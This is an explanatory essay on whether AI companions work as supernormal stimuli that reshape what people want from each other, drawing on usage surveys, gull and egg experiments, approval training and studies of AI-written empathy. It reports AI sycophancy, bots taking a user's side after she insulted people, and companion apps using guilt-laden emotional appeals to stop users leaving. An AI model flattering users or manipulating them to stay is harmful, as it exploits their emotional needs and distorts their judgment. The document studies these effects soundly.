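# AI companions as supernormal stimuli and the drift of human preferences

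## AI companions and the argument about changing preferences

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build systems for this purpose, but people more often use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. In the study of animal behaviour, a supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue for which the response evolved. Critics suspect that AI companions are supernormal stimuli for social needs, and that getting used to them will change what people want from one another.

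*Chatbot Comfort*, an essay by the high school student Lylagrace M., shows what that might look like. She recalls telling three friends in the cafeteria that a family member had slammed her head on the floor. She said it with an awkward chuckle, and they laughed. One of them acted it out. At home she typed the same thing to ChatGPT, and it replied with a sentence of sympathy. From then on she took anything painful to ChatGPT before she considered telling a friend or her girlfriend. Eventually she was spending five to seven hours a week on ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. The bots took her side even when she had pushed or insulted someone. She writes that she liked this "even though I don't really believe it." She also noticed that she got impatient when other people talked about their own lives.

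Later she stopped taking her feelings to ChatGPT, and when she finished the essay she had gone more than two months without doing so. On a walk to the train, she told one of the same friends that her mother never came to her plays or debates. The friend agreed that parents suck and bought her a drink.

It is hard to say whether her preferences changed in between. She may simply have learned that her friends were bad at hearing such things and gone elsewhere for what she had always wanted. Or she may have come to want a listener who never needs a turn, which made friends of ordinary patience seem like poor company. Her impatience suggests that her preferences did change, but her fairly quick return to people suggests that she had wanted them all along.

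Adults can have the same worry about themselves. Scott Criqui, a 45-year-old human resources executive whom Newsday quoted, uses a chatbot as a coach for big decisions and has wondered whether he is isolating himself. He said he could talk to other people, but "I had to remind myself to do that."

Using AI companions may change what people want from one another. If so, developers also have to decide what a companion should be designed to achieve when its behavior shapes the preferences by which people judge it.

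### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Replika and Character.AI are the best-known apps sold as companions. Such apps typically let the user choose a companion's gender, age and background story, and many add synthetic voices, pictures or video calls. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, counted 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025.

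General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini become companions when people use them that way. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", and most of it seems to happen on general assistants. In *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), 467 people who already used AI socially each named a companion. About 75% of those companions ran on a general-purpose model, 20% on a dedicated app and 5% on an AI inside a social platform. About 41% filled the role of a friend, spouse, sibling or romantic partner. The sample doesn't represent the general public, but a law or study that covered only apps sold as companions would have missed most of these people's companions.

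### How many people use them

The estimates run from 4% of adults to 33%, and most of the spread comes from what each survey counted.

At the high end are Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Before running a four-week trial of chatbots that invite a bond, they asked their 2,028 participants, who matched the UK census, about past use. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General assistants accounted for most of it: 68% had used one, against 5% for AI designed for companionship. (The 68% has to be a share of the people who had used AI in this way, since it is twice the share of the whole sample who had.)

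Another UK survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), asked whether people had ever used an AI companion, giving Replika and Character.AI as examples, and about 20% said yes. That is far more than 5%, but the question covered any past use rather than only use in the past year, and some respondents may have counted ChatGPT. Of those who said yes, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and 44% (about 9% of the whole sample) used one at least weekly.

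American figures look lower because the best survey used a narrower question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Only 3% used Character.AI, against 44% for ChatGPT. Using chatbots for emotional support is more common among young adults, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

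Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much higher American figure, 27% of adult internet users. The pollsters counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was to amuse or entertain oneself, which two-thirds of those counted had done, so the 27% is not the share of Americans with an AI friend. Among those counted, 9% had used AI for romantic chat and a fifth had turned to it when lonely. That fifth is a little over 5% of adult internet users, so the two American surveys roughly agree on how many people turn to AI for company when lonely.

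Use is growing, at least among the young. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that the share of American adolescents and young adults who had sought such advice from a chatbot rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025. OpenAI told Newsday that "self-expression", its label for casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, had more than doubled since August 2024, to 9% of all ChatGPT messages.

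The Elon survey comes close to asking about preferences directly when it asks whether people would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends and family. Among the people it counted as companion users, 59% chose friends and family, 27% valued both about equally and 11% chose AI. A single survey can't show whether the 11% came to prefer AI by using it or started using it because they already preferred it. Telling the two apart takes experiments, or at least surveys that follow the same people over time.

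### How companies train a model on ratings

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what text comes next. At that stage, the model can continue a conversation, but it has no steady tendency to be useful or kind to the user.

So developers add further training. In the standard version, they have the model write two replies to the same message and ask a person which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts which reply people will pick. It gives each reply a score. In the usual formula, a gap of one point between two replies means that people should choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that it writes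 replies with higher scores. Some companies also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval training is any training on people's ratings of replies or choices among them.

Training on people's preferences can make a model warmer without a written instruction to be warm. If people tend to choose replies that open with sympathy, those openings score higher and the model produces more of them. The same goes for agreement, which is one suspected source of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm a user's views or conduct whether or not they deserve it. Companies also train modern models on written principles and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where charm does not raise the score.

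Kirk and colleagues point out that people typically rate a system's replies after brief, isolated exchanges, while users may talk to the finished system for months. A rater who sees one kind reply to an upset teenager may reasonably prefer it to a colder one. But the rater never sees the teenager's sixth hour talking to the system that week, or what she is like at lunch with her friends.

### Preferences, and where they come from

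A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, which is different from a belief about what the options are like. Someone who stops confiding in friends because she now thinks they will laugh has changed a belief, and she would confide in them again if she learned that they wouldn't. If she would rather talk to a chatbot even knowing that her friends would listen well, her preference has changed. The two changes can look the same to an observer. Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants, caused by repeated exposure rather than a decision to change.

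Preferences are endogenous when the system, market or institution that is supposed to satisfy them has partly produced them. The word comes from economics, where the simplest models take people's wants as fixed and describe only how well a market meets them. Suppose a canteen salts its soup heavily, and its regulars slowly come to find other soup bland. They really do prefer the canteen's soup, and the sales figures accurately reflect that. But the sales are poor evidence that the cook found out what people wanted and supplied it, because the cook's soup partly created the preference.

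An AI company can be in the canteen's position in two ways. If using its product changes what people like, their loyalty partly reflects that change. If the company then trains its next model on their ratings, that model will also reflect their changed preferences.

### The argument in five premises

People who worry about AI companions usually express the worry as a single claim, that the companions are too good at being liked and will make people find each other less satisfying. This claim rests on five premises.

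1. Exaggerated cues can draw stronger responses than natural ones.
2. AI companions present exaggerated cues of this kind for social needs.
3. Approval training pushes AI systems towards presenting them.
4. Repeated exposure to them changes what people want from one another.
5. Preferences that a system has changed cannot by themselves show that it serves its users well.

If all five hold, high ratings and loyal users are weak evidence that AI companions do people good, and training harder on those signals could make things worse.

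In the blog post *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra argues for the first two at length. The exaggerated cues he describes are "unconditional positive regard, endless patience, and perfect attentiveness", without the friction of a real relationship. One respondent to an Elon University survey praised AI for much the same qualities, calling it "endlessly patient and always polite", as people would be if they were happier and less flawed. Mishra also expects companies to tune their systems for engagement, and fears that people will gradually detach from human relationships. He argues by analogy with birds' eggs and junk food, and does not measure what people want before and after using chatbots.

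The premise about evidence is the least familiar of the five, so an example with made-up numbers may help. Suppose a man rates an evening talking with a flattering chatbot 6 out of 10 and an evening with a blunt old friend 7. After a year of heavy chatbot use, he rates the chatbot 7 and the friend 5, though neither has changed. A company that looked only at the ratings would conclude that it was serving him better than before, and better than his friend does. Perhaps it is, but the ratings can't establish that, because his standard changed along with them. In the youth survey that AJMC covered, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot found it helpful. The same caution would apply to that figure if using the chatbot had changed what they counted as help.

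The five premises do not imply that the change is bad. When Lylagrace M. first told ChatGPT about a quarrel over race, it asked her questions that she thought none of her lighter-skinned friends could have helped her with. A person who has been properly listened to for the first time may start to expect more from a partner, and that expectation may be justified.

Any of the premises could also be false while the others are true. Exaggerated cues might fool nesting birds but have little effect on people, and chatbots could still change their users' tastes through habit. Or such cues might work on people, but chatbots might not supply them, since a chatbot can't offer physical touch and gives up nothing to spend time with someone. Companies might script the affection by hand, in which case approval training would not be the cause. Approval training might even make chatbots less affectionate,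 if raters find gushing replies tiresome. People might enjoy AI companions for years and still want the same things from their friends, much as readers of novels do not expect their neighbours to talk like the characters. The claim about evidence is philosophical, and someone who thinks a person's present preferences are the only standard will reject it whatever the experiments find.

Some parts of the argument are also less necessary than others. The conclusion about ratings doesn't depend on companions being supernormal stimuli. It requires only that people's preferences change and that changed preferences are poor evidence. The animal analogy and the account of training add a reason to expect the change and a guess at its direction, towards wanting more patience and agreement than another person can supply. They would also explain how the change could happen without anyone at the company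 intending it.

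## What a supernormal stimulus is

The claim that exaggerated cues can draw stronger responses than natural ones comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Much of the evidence concerns gulls, and the most famous part has an odd history.

Ethologists in the 1930s and 1940s noticed that animals often react to only a small part of what they can see. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen describes how a robin defending its territory would attack a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, which had a brown breast. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in spring, attacked crude models with red undersides much more than realistic models without the red.

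Tinbergen called such features sign stimuli. Reacting to them usually works, because a red breast in a robin's territory nearly always belongs to another robin. But an experimenter can build an object with more of the feature than any real animal has.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck held model heads in front of chicks, changed the models feature by feature and counted the pecks. In their 1950 report, the model that drew the most pecks was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, though it looked very little like a gull.

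Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison on a closely related species that has the same red spot. Her 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Each chick got 30 seconds with each of three models, in random order: a flat card head in profile, a card head as seen from below, and a red rod 3 mm thick with three white stripes. The chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, the profile 17.1 times and the view from below 16.2 times.

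The rod drew about 27% more pecks than a card model of a gull's head. The card was a fair comparison because, in another test, chicks had pecked at a card head about as often as at a real one. The chicks clearly preferred the rod, although they still pecked often at the head.

The view from below tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation. They had suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from underneath, where the spot looks long and thin, like the rod. If they were right, the view from below should have drawn a stronger response than the profile, but it didn't.

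Ross-Smith then added the rod's features to the card head one at a time. With 22 new chicks, the ordinary head drew 10.4 pecks. White stripes raised that to 17.1 and a red bill to 13.9, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, and the rod, which had all four features, drew 10.5 more pecks than the ordinary head. Tinbergen had described this kind of addition in 1948, comparing it to several streams filling one reservoir. Several moderate features can therefore combine to produce a very strong response, even if none of them is extreme.

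The stripes are puzzling, though, because no gull has white stripes on its bill. Ross-Smith suspects that the chicks respond to the rod as food, since parents in her colony feed the youngest chicks reddish, segmented worms. She could not rule out that the stripes just happen to excite a chick's visual system. So it is unclear what natural thing even the best-known supernormal stimulus exaggerates.

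### The experiment Tinbergen never ran

Tinbergen's original data sheets, which he left in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, show that gull chicks pecked most at a model with a black spot, although textbooks say he showed that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours.

The biologist Carel ten Cate obtained the sheets and compared them with what Tinbergen published. Machteld (2013), a former student of his, reproduces the summary of the resulting essay on her blog. Over the years, Tinbergen's descriptions of the experiment moved further from the data, including on when and how he had done the experiment. Tinbergen had decided that his method was flawed because he had shown the chicks the red-spotted model more often than any other. He adjusted the figures to correct for that, and red then scored highest.

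A correction like that could easily be wishful thinking. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested it by running both versions of the experiment with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red-spotted model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it was not the chicks' favourite. When they showed every model equally often, it came first and the order of the others stayed the same. The chicks had lost interest in the red-spotted model because they had seen it too often.

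Tinbergen correctly guessed the result of an experiment he never did, but that doesn't excuse the way he reported it. The test by ten Cate and colleagues supports the preference for red, but it concerned only the colour of the spot, so evidence for the striped rod has to come from work like Ross-Smith's.

### Eggs that are too big

A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will roll it back in, so experimenters can use this behaviour to test what the gull treats as an egg. In the 1948 review, Tinbergen reports that blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well with herring gulls, but red eggs did not. A gull with a red wooden egg would begin to sit down, see the colour, peck at the egg and begin to sit down again.

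Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took the question much further, painting about 200 fake eggs and taking them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about colour or spots and rejected flat or square eggs. But if an object is big and has rounded corners, "the gull will do anything in its power to retrieve it."

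Baerends and his colleague Drent gave gulls pairs of artificial eggs to choose between. Their Groningen group continued this work for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, and *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (Ruwet, 1999) reviews it. The choice matters because a giant egg is supernormal only if a gull picks it over an egg of normal size. Retrieving a giant egg when nothing else is on offer shows only that the gull will accept it.

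In the example most people remember, Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a kind of shorebird, trying to sit on an enormous dummy egg instead of a normal-sized one. The dummy would never hatch, and a bird trying to sit on it isn't warming its own eggs.

### Why animals respond this way

Some birds prefer eggs too large for them to sit on. *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) proposes that this preference persists because the birds' ancestors never encountered such eggs. Suppose that gulls sometimes found pebbles and broken bits of shell in their nests, all smaller than an egg. Gulls that preferred small objects would have wasted time on them and left fewer young, so a preference for larger objects would have spread. Since no egg the size of a football ever turned up, preferring one did a gull no harm, and natural selection didn't remove the preference.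 It could extend past the largest real egg and go unnoticed until an ethologist tested gulls with dummy eggs.

A response can also begin with a preference that evolved for another purpose. Several species of fish prefer red mates, even in species whose males aren't red, possibly because red is the colour of nutritious food. Ross-Smith's idea about worms is the same kind of explanation.

Animals sometimes exploit other species' responses to exaggerated cues. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the cuckoo chick's big, colourful mouth and intense begging calls can stimulate the foster parents more than their own chicks do. These cues aren't new to the host species, and responding to them does the hosts severe harm.

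Learning can produce the same pattern within a single lifetime. Suppose a researcher rewards an animal for responding to a circle of size 5 and gives it nothing for responding to a circle of size 4. The animal learns to respond to 5, and the habit spreads to similar sizes. It also learns to hold back at 4, and that spreads too. In the simplest model each tendency is a bell-shaped curve, and the response is the difference between them. If both curves have a width (standard deviation) of 1, and their heights are 1 and 0.6, the net response to a circle of size *x* is

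R(*x*) = e^(−(*x* − 5)²/2) − 0.6 e^(−(*x* − 4)²/2)

| Size of circle | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The strongest response, about 0.70, comes at roughly size 5.35, which the animal has never seen. At size 5, the response is still considerably inhibited because 5 resembles 4. With a slightly larger circle, the attraction weakens a little and the inhibition weakens more. Psychologists call this peak shift because the peak of the response has moved away from the unrewarded side.

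Circles larger than about size 5.7 draw a weaker response than the rewarded circle, and by size 7 there is almost no response. The peak shifts noticeably only when the two training sizes are similar. If the unrewarded circle had been size 2, the peak would be at 5.02, which is almost no shift.

Caricature may work similarly. According to Scientific American's *Extreme Function*, a cartoonist drawing Richard Nixon exaggerates what distinguishes his face from the average man's, and the drawing looks more like Nixon than Nixon does.

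*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. The patterns were much the same whether an animal had learned the response or inherited it. The kind of cue did matter. If a change only rearranges the stimulation that reaches the senses, the response follows a bell-shaped curve whose peak is not much higher than the response to familiar things. If the change adds stimulation, as when a sound gets louder, the response often keeps rising.

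The circles may therefore be a slightly oversimplified example. A bigger circle stimulates more of the eye, so the real response to size could keep rising where the model predicts a collapse. The chicks' response to the thickness of the gulls' rod was closer to the model. When Ross-Smith tested seven thicknesses on 54 chicks, a 1 mm rod drew 13.3 pecks, rods of 3 and 4.5 mm drew 18.6 each, and a 12 mm rod drew 15.7. Exaggeration stops strengthening the response much sooner for some cues than for others, so anyone who calls a cue supernormal has to find out which kind it is.

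### Exploiting a preference and changing it

A supernormal stimulus exploits a preference that the animal already has. The youngest chick Ross-Smith tested was less than four hours old, and whatever made the chicks peck harder at the rod was there before they saw one. The concept does not imply that exposure changes the preference.

Although the animal in the peak shift example learned its preference, it did so from the circles of sizes 4 and 5. The circle of size 5.35 was not part of the training and only fitted the preference that resulted, so peak shift is not an exception.

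Exposure can also change a preference, and the gull experiments found different effects. The chicks that ten Cate and colleagues tested lost interest in the red-spotted model when they saw it too often. Ross-Smith found nearly the opposite of what critics of AI companions fear. One group of chicks saw mostly models with at least three of the rod's features, and another saw mostly models with only one. The first group pecked at the ordinary head 20.1 times in 30 seconds, and the second 10.4 times. If exaggerated models had spoiled the chicks for normal ones, the first group should have pecked at it less. Ross-Smith thinks the attractive models raised their pecking in general. The two groups were different birds on different days, so the comparison isn't as clean as the one between the rod and the head.

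Ordinary experience may change gulls more. Among chicks that had spent some time with their parents, the heavier ones, which were presumably older, pecked more at real heads and less at flat card heads than the lighter ones did. The heavier chicks had probably learned what a parent looks like. But food preferences can persist regardless of early diet, as *Early-life diet does not affect preference for fish in herring gulls* reports.

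The evidence above shows that the two claims need different experiments, though it doesn't show how chatbots affect teenagers. To show that a cue is supernormal, a researcher offers it alongside the natural one and sees which gets the stronger response. To show that it changes a preference, the researcher must measure the response to the natural cue before and after exposure, or compare exposed animals with similar unexposed ones.

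### When the term applies

Experimenters can test supernormal stimuli on gulls by building models and counting pecks, but writers often call something a supernormal stimulus for people just because it is modern and hard to resist. The term explains more if we apply it only to things that meet four conditions.

1. There is a known natural cue, and people or animals have an existing response to it.
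2. The artificial version exaggerates that cue by degrees, so that a researcher can turn it up or down and watch the response change.
3. The artificial version draws a stronger response than the natural one when both are equally available.
4. Responding to it has a cost, such as time or effort taken from the thing that the response is for.

The ethologists' definition requires only the stronger response. The fourth condition belongs here because people who apply the term to human life nearly always mean it as a warning. An experiment on gulls shows what the harm could look like. *Families on the spot* (2009), a field experiment, changed the size of the red spot on one member of yellow-legged gull pairs. Its summary reports that the partners of birds with enlarged spots doubled their feeding effort, which is a real strain on a parent, though it may also be good for the chicks.

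The striped rod fits the second and third conditions well but the first poorly, because nobody has settled which natural cue it exaggerates.

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has done the most to extend the idea to humans. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), she points out that animals mostly encounter such stimuli when an experimenter builds them, whereas people make their own, "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs." In *Supernormal stimuli*, an article in The Scientist introducing the book, she describes male chickadees, whose high crests are a sign of health. When researchers put little pointed caps on the runts, females lined up to mate with them and passed over healthier males without caps.

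Her list of human examples is more mixed. A stuffed animal has the large eyes and round face of a baby, but a child who loves one usually loses nothing by it. It is hard to say what natural cue the atomic bomb exaggerates. People may build bombs out of fear and aggression that evolved long ago, but that makes a bomb a tool for acting on an instinct, as many other things are.

Junk food is a better case because people liked sweetness, a cue to energy, long before anyone refined sugar, and because a manufacturer can adjust the sugar in a drink step by step. Most people like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a point, and then find it sickly, so the curve looks more like the one for rod thickness than the one for loudness.

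The third condition takes more care to test. Sales figures aren't enough, because junk food is also cheap, heavily advertised and easy to find, and people may buy it for those reasons rather than for the sugar. A proper test would offer the same people a sweeter and a less sweet version of a food, at the same price and with the same effort, and record which they chose and how much they ate.

The harm from sweets depends on how much someone eats. Living on them is bad for the teeth and much else, but a bar of chocolate at the end of a long walk does little harm and gives a lot of pleasure. A reviewer in *The Wall Street Journal* called Barrett's book timely but thought she had failed to weigh the harms of supernormal stimuli against their often considerable benefits. That criticism is fair, because a stronger response is not harmful in itself and somebody still has to show what people lose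 by it.

Barrett is fairly hopeful. She thinks recognizing a supernormal stimulus is the most important step, because people, unlike birds, can then use their intellect to overrule the instinct. That advice suits a stimulus that only exploits a preference. Someone who recognizes why sweets are so appealing can stop eating them and enjoy an apple as much as ever. But if years of eating sweets have made apples taste dull, recognizing this won't make them taste good again, at least not straight away.

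## Whether AI companions outdo people on social cues

If AI companions are supernormal stimuli, they must exaggerate some natural cue. The most likely one is what psychologists call perceived partner responsiveness, the sense that another person understands you, cares about you and accepts your feelings as reasonable. People get this sense from small things, such as a friend remembering to ask how the interview went.

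People also respond to how reliably someone is there and how closely they listen. And they respond to signs that someone needs them, which is why it is hard to walk away from a crying friend. To count as supernormal, an AI companion would have to offer more of at least one of these cues than people do, and draw a stronger response than a person who was just as easy to reach.

### Comfort and guilt

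De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues in detail that AI companions outdo people on social cues. He starts from attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers and later extended to adult relationships. According to the theory, distress triggers an innate drive to seek out someone reliable. People like to stay close to that person, suffer when they are apart, turn to them for comfort and feel braver elsewhere because of them. De Freitas finds signs of all four in users of companion apps, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative.

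He calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that people, pets and celebrities have only in part. Of the seven features he compares, humans lack two, constant availability and freedom from judgment. Pets have both, but a dog can't understand its owner's personal problems. AI companions have all seven, at least to some degree.

An AI companion can have a social cue without exaggerating it. The combination of cues could still be powerful, since the striped rod appealed to gull chicks because it combined several moderate features. Ross-Smith showed the same chicks both the rod and the card head, but the evidence on companions is less direct. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. But these users had chosen a companion app and kept using it, perhaps because they had few people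 to talk to. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships.

De Freitas's more original idea is that a companion can trigger caregiving, a separate drive to protect and comfort someone in distress, by seeming to need the user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion users, one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Users could find it unnatural when the AI suddenly turned to its own needs, but still end up comforting it.

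An audit cited by De Freitas found that all five major companion apps it covered used emotional appeals, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", when users tried to leave. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons something that seems to be suffering.

AI companions might exaggerate the cues that the attachment system responds to, which are availability, validation and apparent empathy, and the signs of need that the caregiving system responds to.

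### How people rate written sympathy

The best evidence that AI outdoes people comes from experiments in which people rate supportive messages. The University of Toronto paper *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* reports four such experiments, in which participants thought ChatGPT's replies conveyed more care, validation and understanding than replies from ordinary people or trained crisis responders. Those three qualities are almost exactly the components of perceived partner responsiveness.

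*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pooled studies of this kind. All 19 of its comparisons favoured AI, and Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, give the average advantage as 0.54. The number is a standardized difference, usually written *d*:

*d* = (average rating of AI messages − average rating of human messages) ÷ standard deviation

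*d* measures the gap relative to the standard deviation, which is how much ratings typically vary. (The meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for sample size.) If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.54 means that the average AI message scores higher than about 71% of the human ones. If we draw one message of each kind at random, the AI message has a clear advantage, but it scores higher only about 65% of the time.

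The gap is wider in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies and found that ChatGPT's replies were rated 0.87 standard deviations more empathetic than those of human professionals. With a gap that size, ChatGPT's reply would be rated higher in about 73% of random pairs of one ChatGPT reply and one human reply. The studies used text alone and relied on proxy raters instead of the patients themselves.

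Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the language of the messages into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice and sharing a similar experience. GPT-4o paraphrased in 99% of its replies and validated feelings in 96%. In their main sample, 83–90% of the AI replies followed one template, which begins with paraphrasing and validation and then moves on to advice and information. People wrote more varied messages. In one sample, 68% of the Reddit commenters shared a similar experience of their own. In another, 17% of the human writers did so and the models never did.

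AI sympathy may be closer to a well-formed version of ordinary human sympathy than to an exaggerated one. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes the psychologist Mark Thornton, who compares it to the average guess at a 1906 livestock fair, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow. Most guesses were off, but their average was very close. A language model has learned from an enormous number of people comforting each other, and Thornton thinks it produces something like their average, without the clumsiness of any one person.

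In one study in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants rated AI replies more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than replies from undergraduate research assistants. In another, the human replies came from crisis responders or from people whose messages had already earned high ratings, and the gap was only about 0.2 points. The two studies also used different situations, so better human writing may not explain the whole change. AI seems to have a large advantage over a typical stranger but only a small one over a skilled stranger.

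### What people choose

People tend to rate a message lower when they think a machine wrote it. In the nine studies of *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations, and they found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. But when Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people an AI-written dating profile, the label made no significant difference to how close they felt to the supposed partner.

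Choices are a better test than ratings, because a gull shows what it prefers by picking one egg over another. Wenger and colleagues gave people a choice of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants imagined a painful situation, such as finding that their father had died before they could tell him how much they cared, then picked a deck and read a reply that actually came from that source. They did this up to 20 times.

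In three studies, participants picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, although they rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. A fourth study, which used people's own experiences, had similar results. The preference is modest, and a quarter of the participants in the first study picked AI more often than not. In another experiment, only people who had chosen AI support rated it higher.

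Participants picked a deck before seeing the reply, whereas a gull sees both eggs, so one could object that they were choosing between labels. But they had many rounds to learn that the AI deck gave replies they liked better, and they still leaned towards the human one. Some of them may have wanted a person to read about their trouble, however well the machine wrote.

### Whole conversations

Evidence from longer exchanges, which are closer to companionship than reading a single message, is less favourable to AI. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with chatbots, robots and virtual characters. People liked the machines less (*g* = −0.35) and had less sense that someone was there (*g* = −0.28). Rapport and satisfaction were about the same.

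These results are weaker evidence against AI companions than they look. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, so many tested machines far less fluent than current ones. In interactions that were mainly about communication, the gap in liking was only −0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also included only studies in which the machine and the human performed equally well. That is a sensible way to test whether people mind that their partner is a machine, but it can't detect an advantage that comes from a machine doing more than a person would.

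For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, varying the chatbot's social cues. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to behave in a particular companionable way, such as validating the user, claiming to have emotions or using endearments. More than 4,000 people read some of the conversations and rated the chatbots. Companionable behaviour made the chatbots very slightly less likable than neutral ones, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale in an American sample and 0.04 points across four countries.

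Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user did consistently badly. This is unsurprising, since one example answers a question with "Well, my darling". The raters were also reading someone else's conversation, and may have cringed at an endearment that a lonely user would welcome. The study provides weaker evidence about validation, because 57% of the conversations whose instructions had not asked for validation contained it anyway. It also did not compare chatbots with people. Still, the results suggest that adding more of a social cue can put people off, and Kirk and colleagues likewise found that moderate relationship-seeking behaviour appealed most.

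Two experiments compared how well chatbots and real people relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another participant or YouTube, or doing nothing. The chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as another participant did, and better than YouTube. In a further week-long study, people felt less lonely after each session, but the benefits didn't accumulate from day to day.

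*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, by Li, Folk and colleagues, reports a two-week experiment on 296 first-semester university students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%.

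De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are fair criticisms of the comparison, but the chance of running into the other person on campus is part of what a fellow student offers.

The result counts against the idea that a very supportive chatbot meets the need for company better than an ordinary person does. But it doesn't rule out that the chatbot is a supernormal stimulus, since an animal can prefer such a stimulus without benefiting from it, as the oystercatcher did with its dummy egg. Students might have found the chatbot more appealing than their partner and still ended the fortnight as lonely as before. To test this, the researchers would have had to let students choose which of the two to text.

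### What a chatbot leaves out

A text chatbot can't hug anyone, but Bruni (2026), in *Artificial companions shape embodied desire and human attraction*, notes that physical cues vary by product, since voice adds tone and a robot can add touch. Even a robot doesn't share the user's exposure to injury and loss. Shared history has a similar limit, because a chatbot with a good memory can bring up last year's funeral but didn't attend it or lose anyone.

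Human attention is also valuable because the person offering it gives something up, such as an hour spent listening to a friend. The Association for Psychological Science suggests that this sacrifice is one reason people discount sympathy from a machine. Desmond Ong, a psychologist it quotes, adds that sympathy between people builds a relationship they can draw on when they need help later.

Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments thought the AI replies showed more effort than the human ones, even though they knew which were which. When a person writes a long and careful message, it usually means that they took time over it. A language model can produce the same signs of effort, and more of them, in seconds and without the effort they usually indicate.

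### Which cues qualify

Apparent understanding, validation and effort in short written messages come closest to meeting the conditions for a supernormal stimulus. People already respond to these cues, developers can strengthen or weaken them, and people rate the AI version higher. But most comparisons are with messages from strangers, and people who can choose still lean towards a human. Present evidence therefore doesn't show that the higher ratings reliably lead to a stronger preference for AI.

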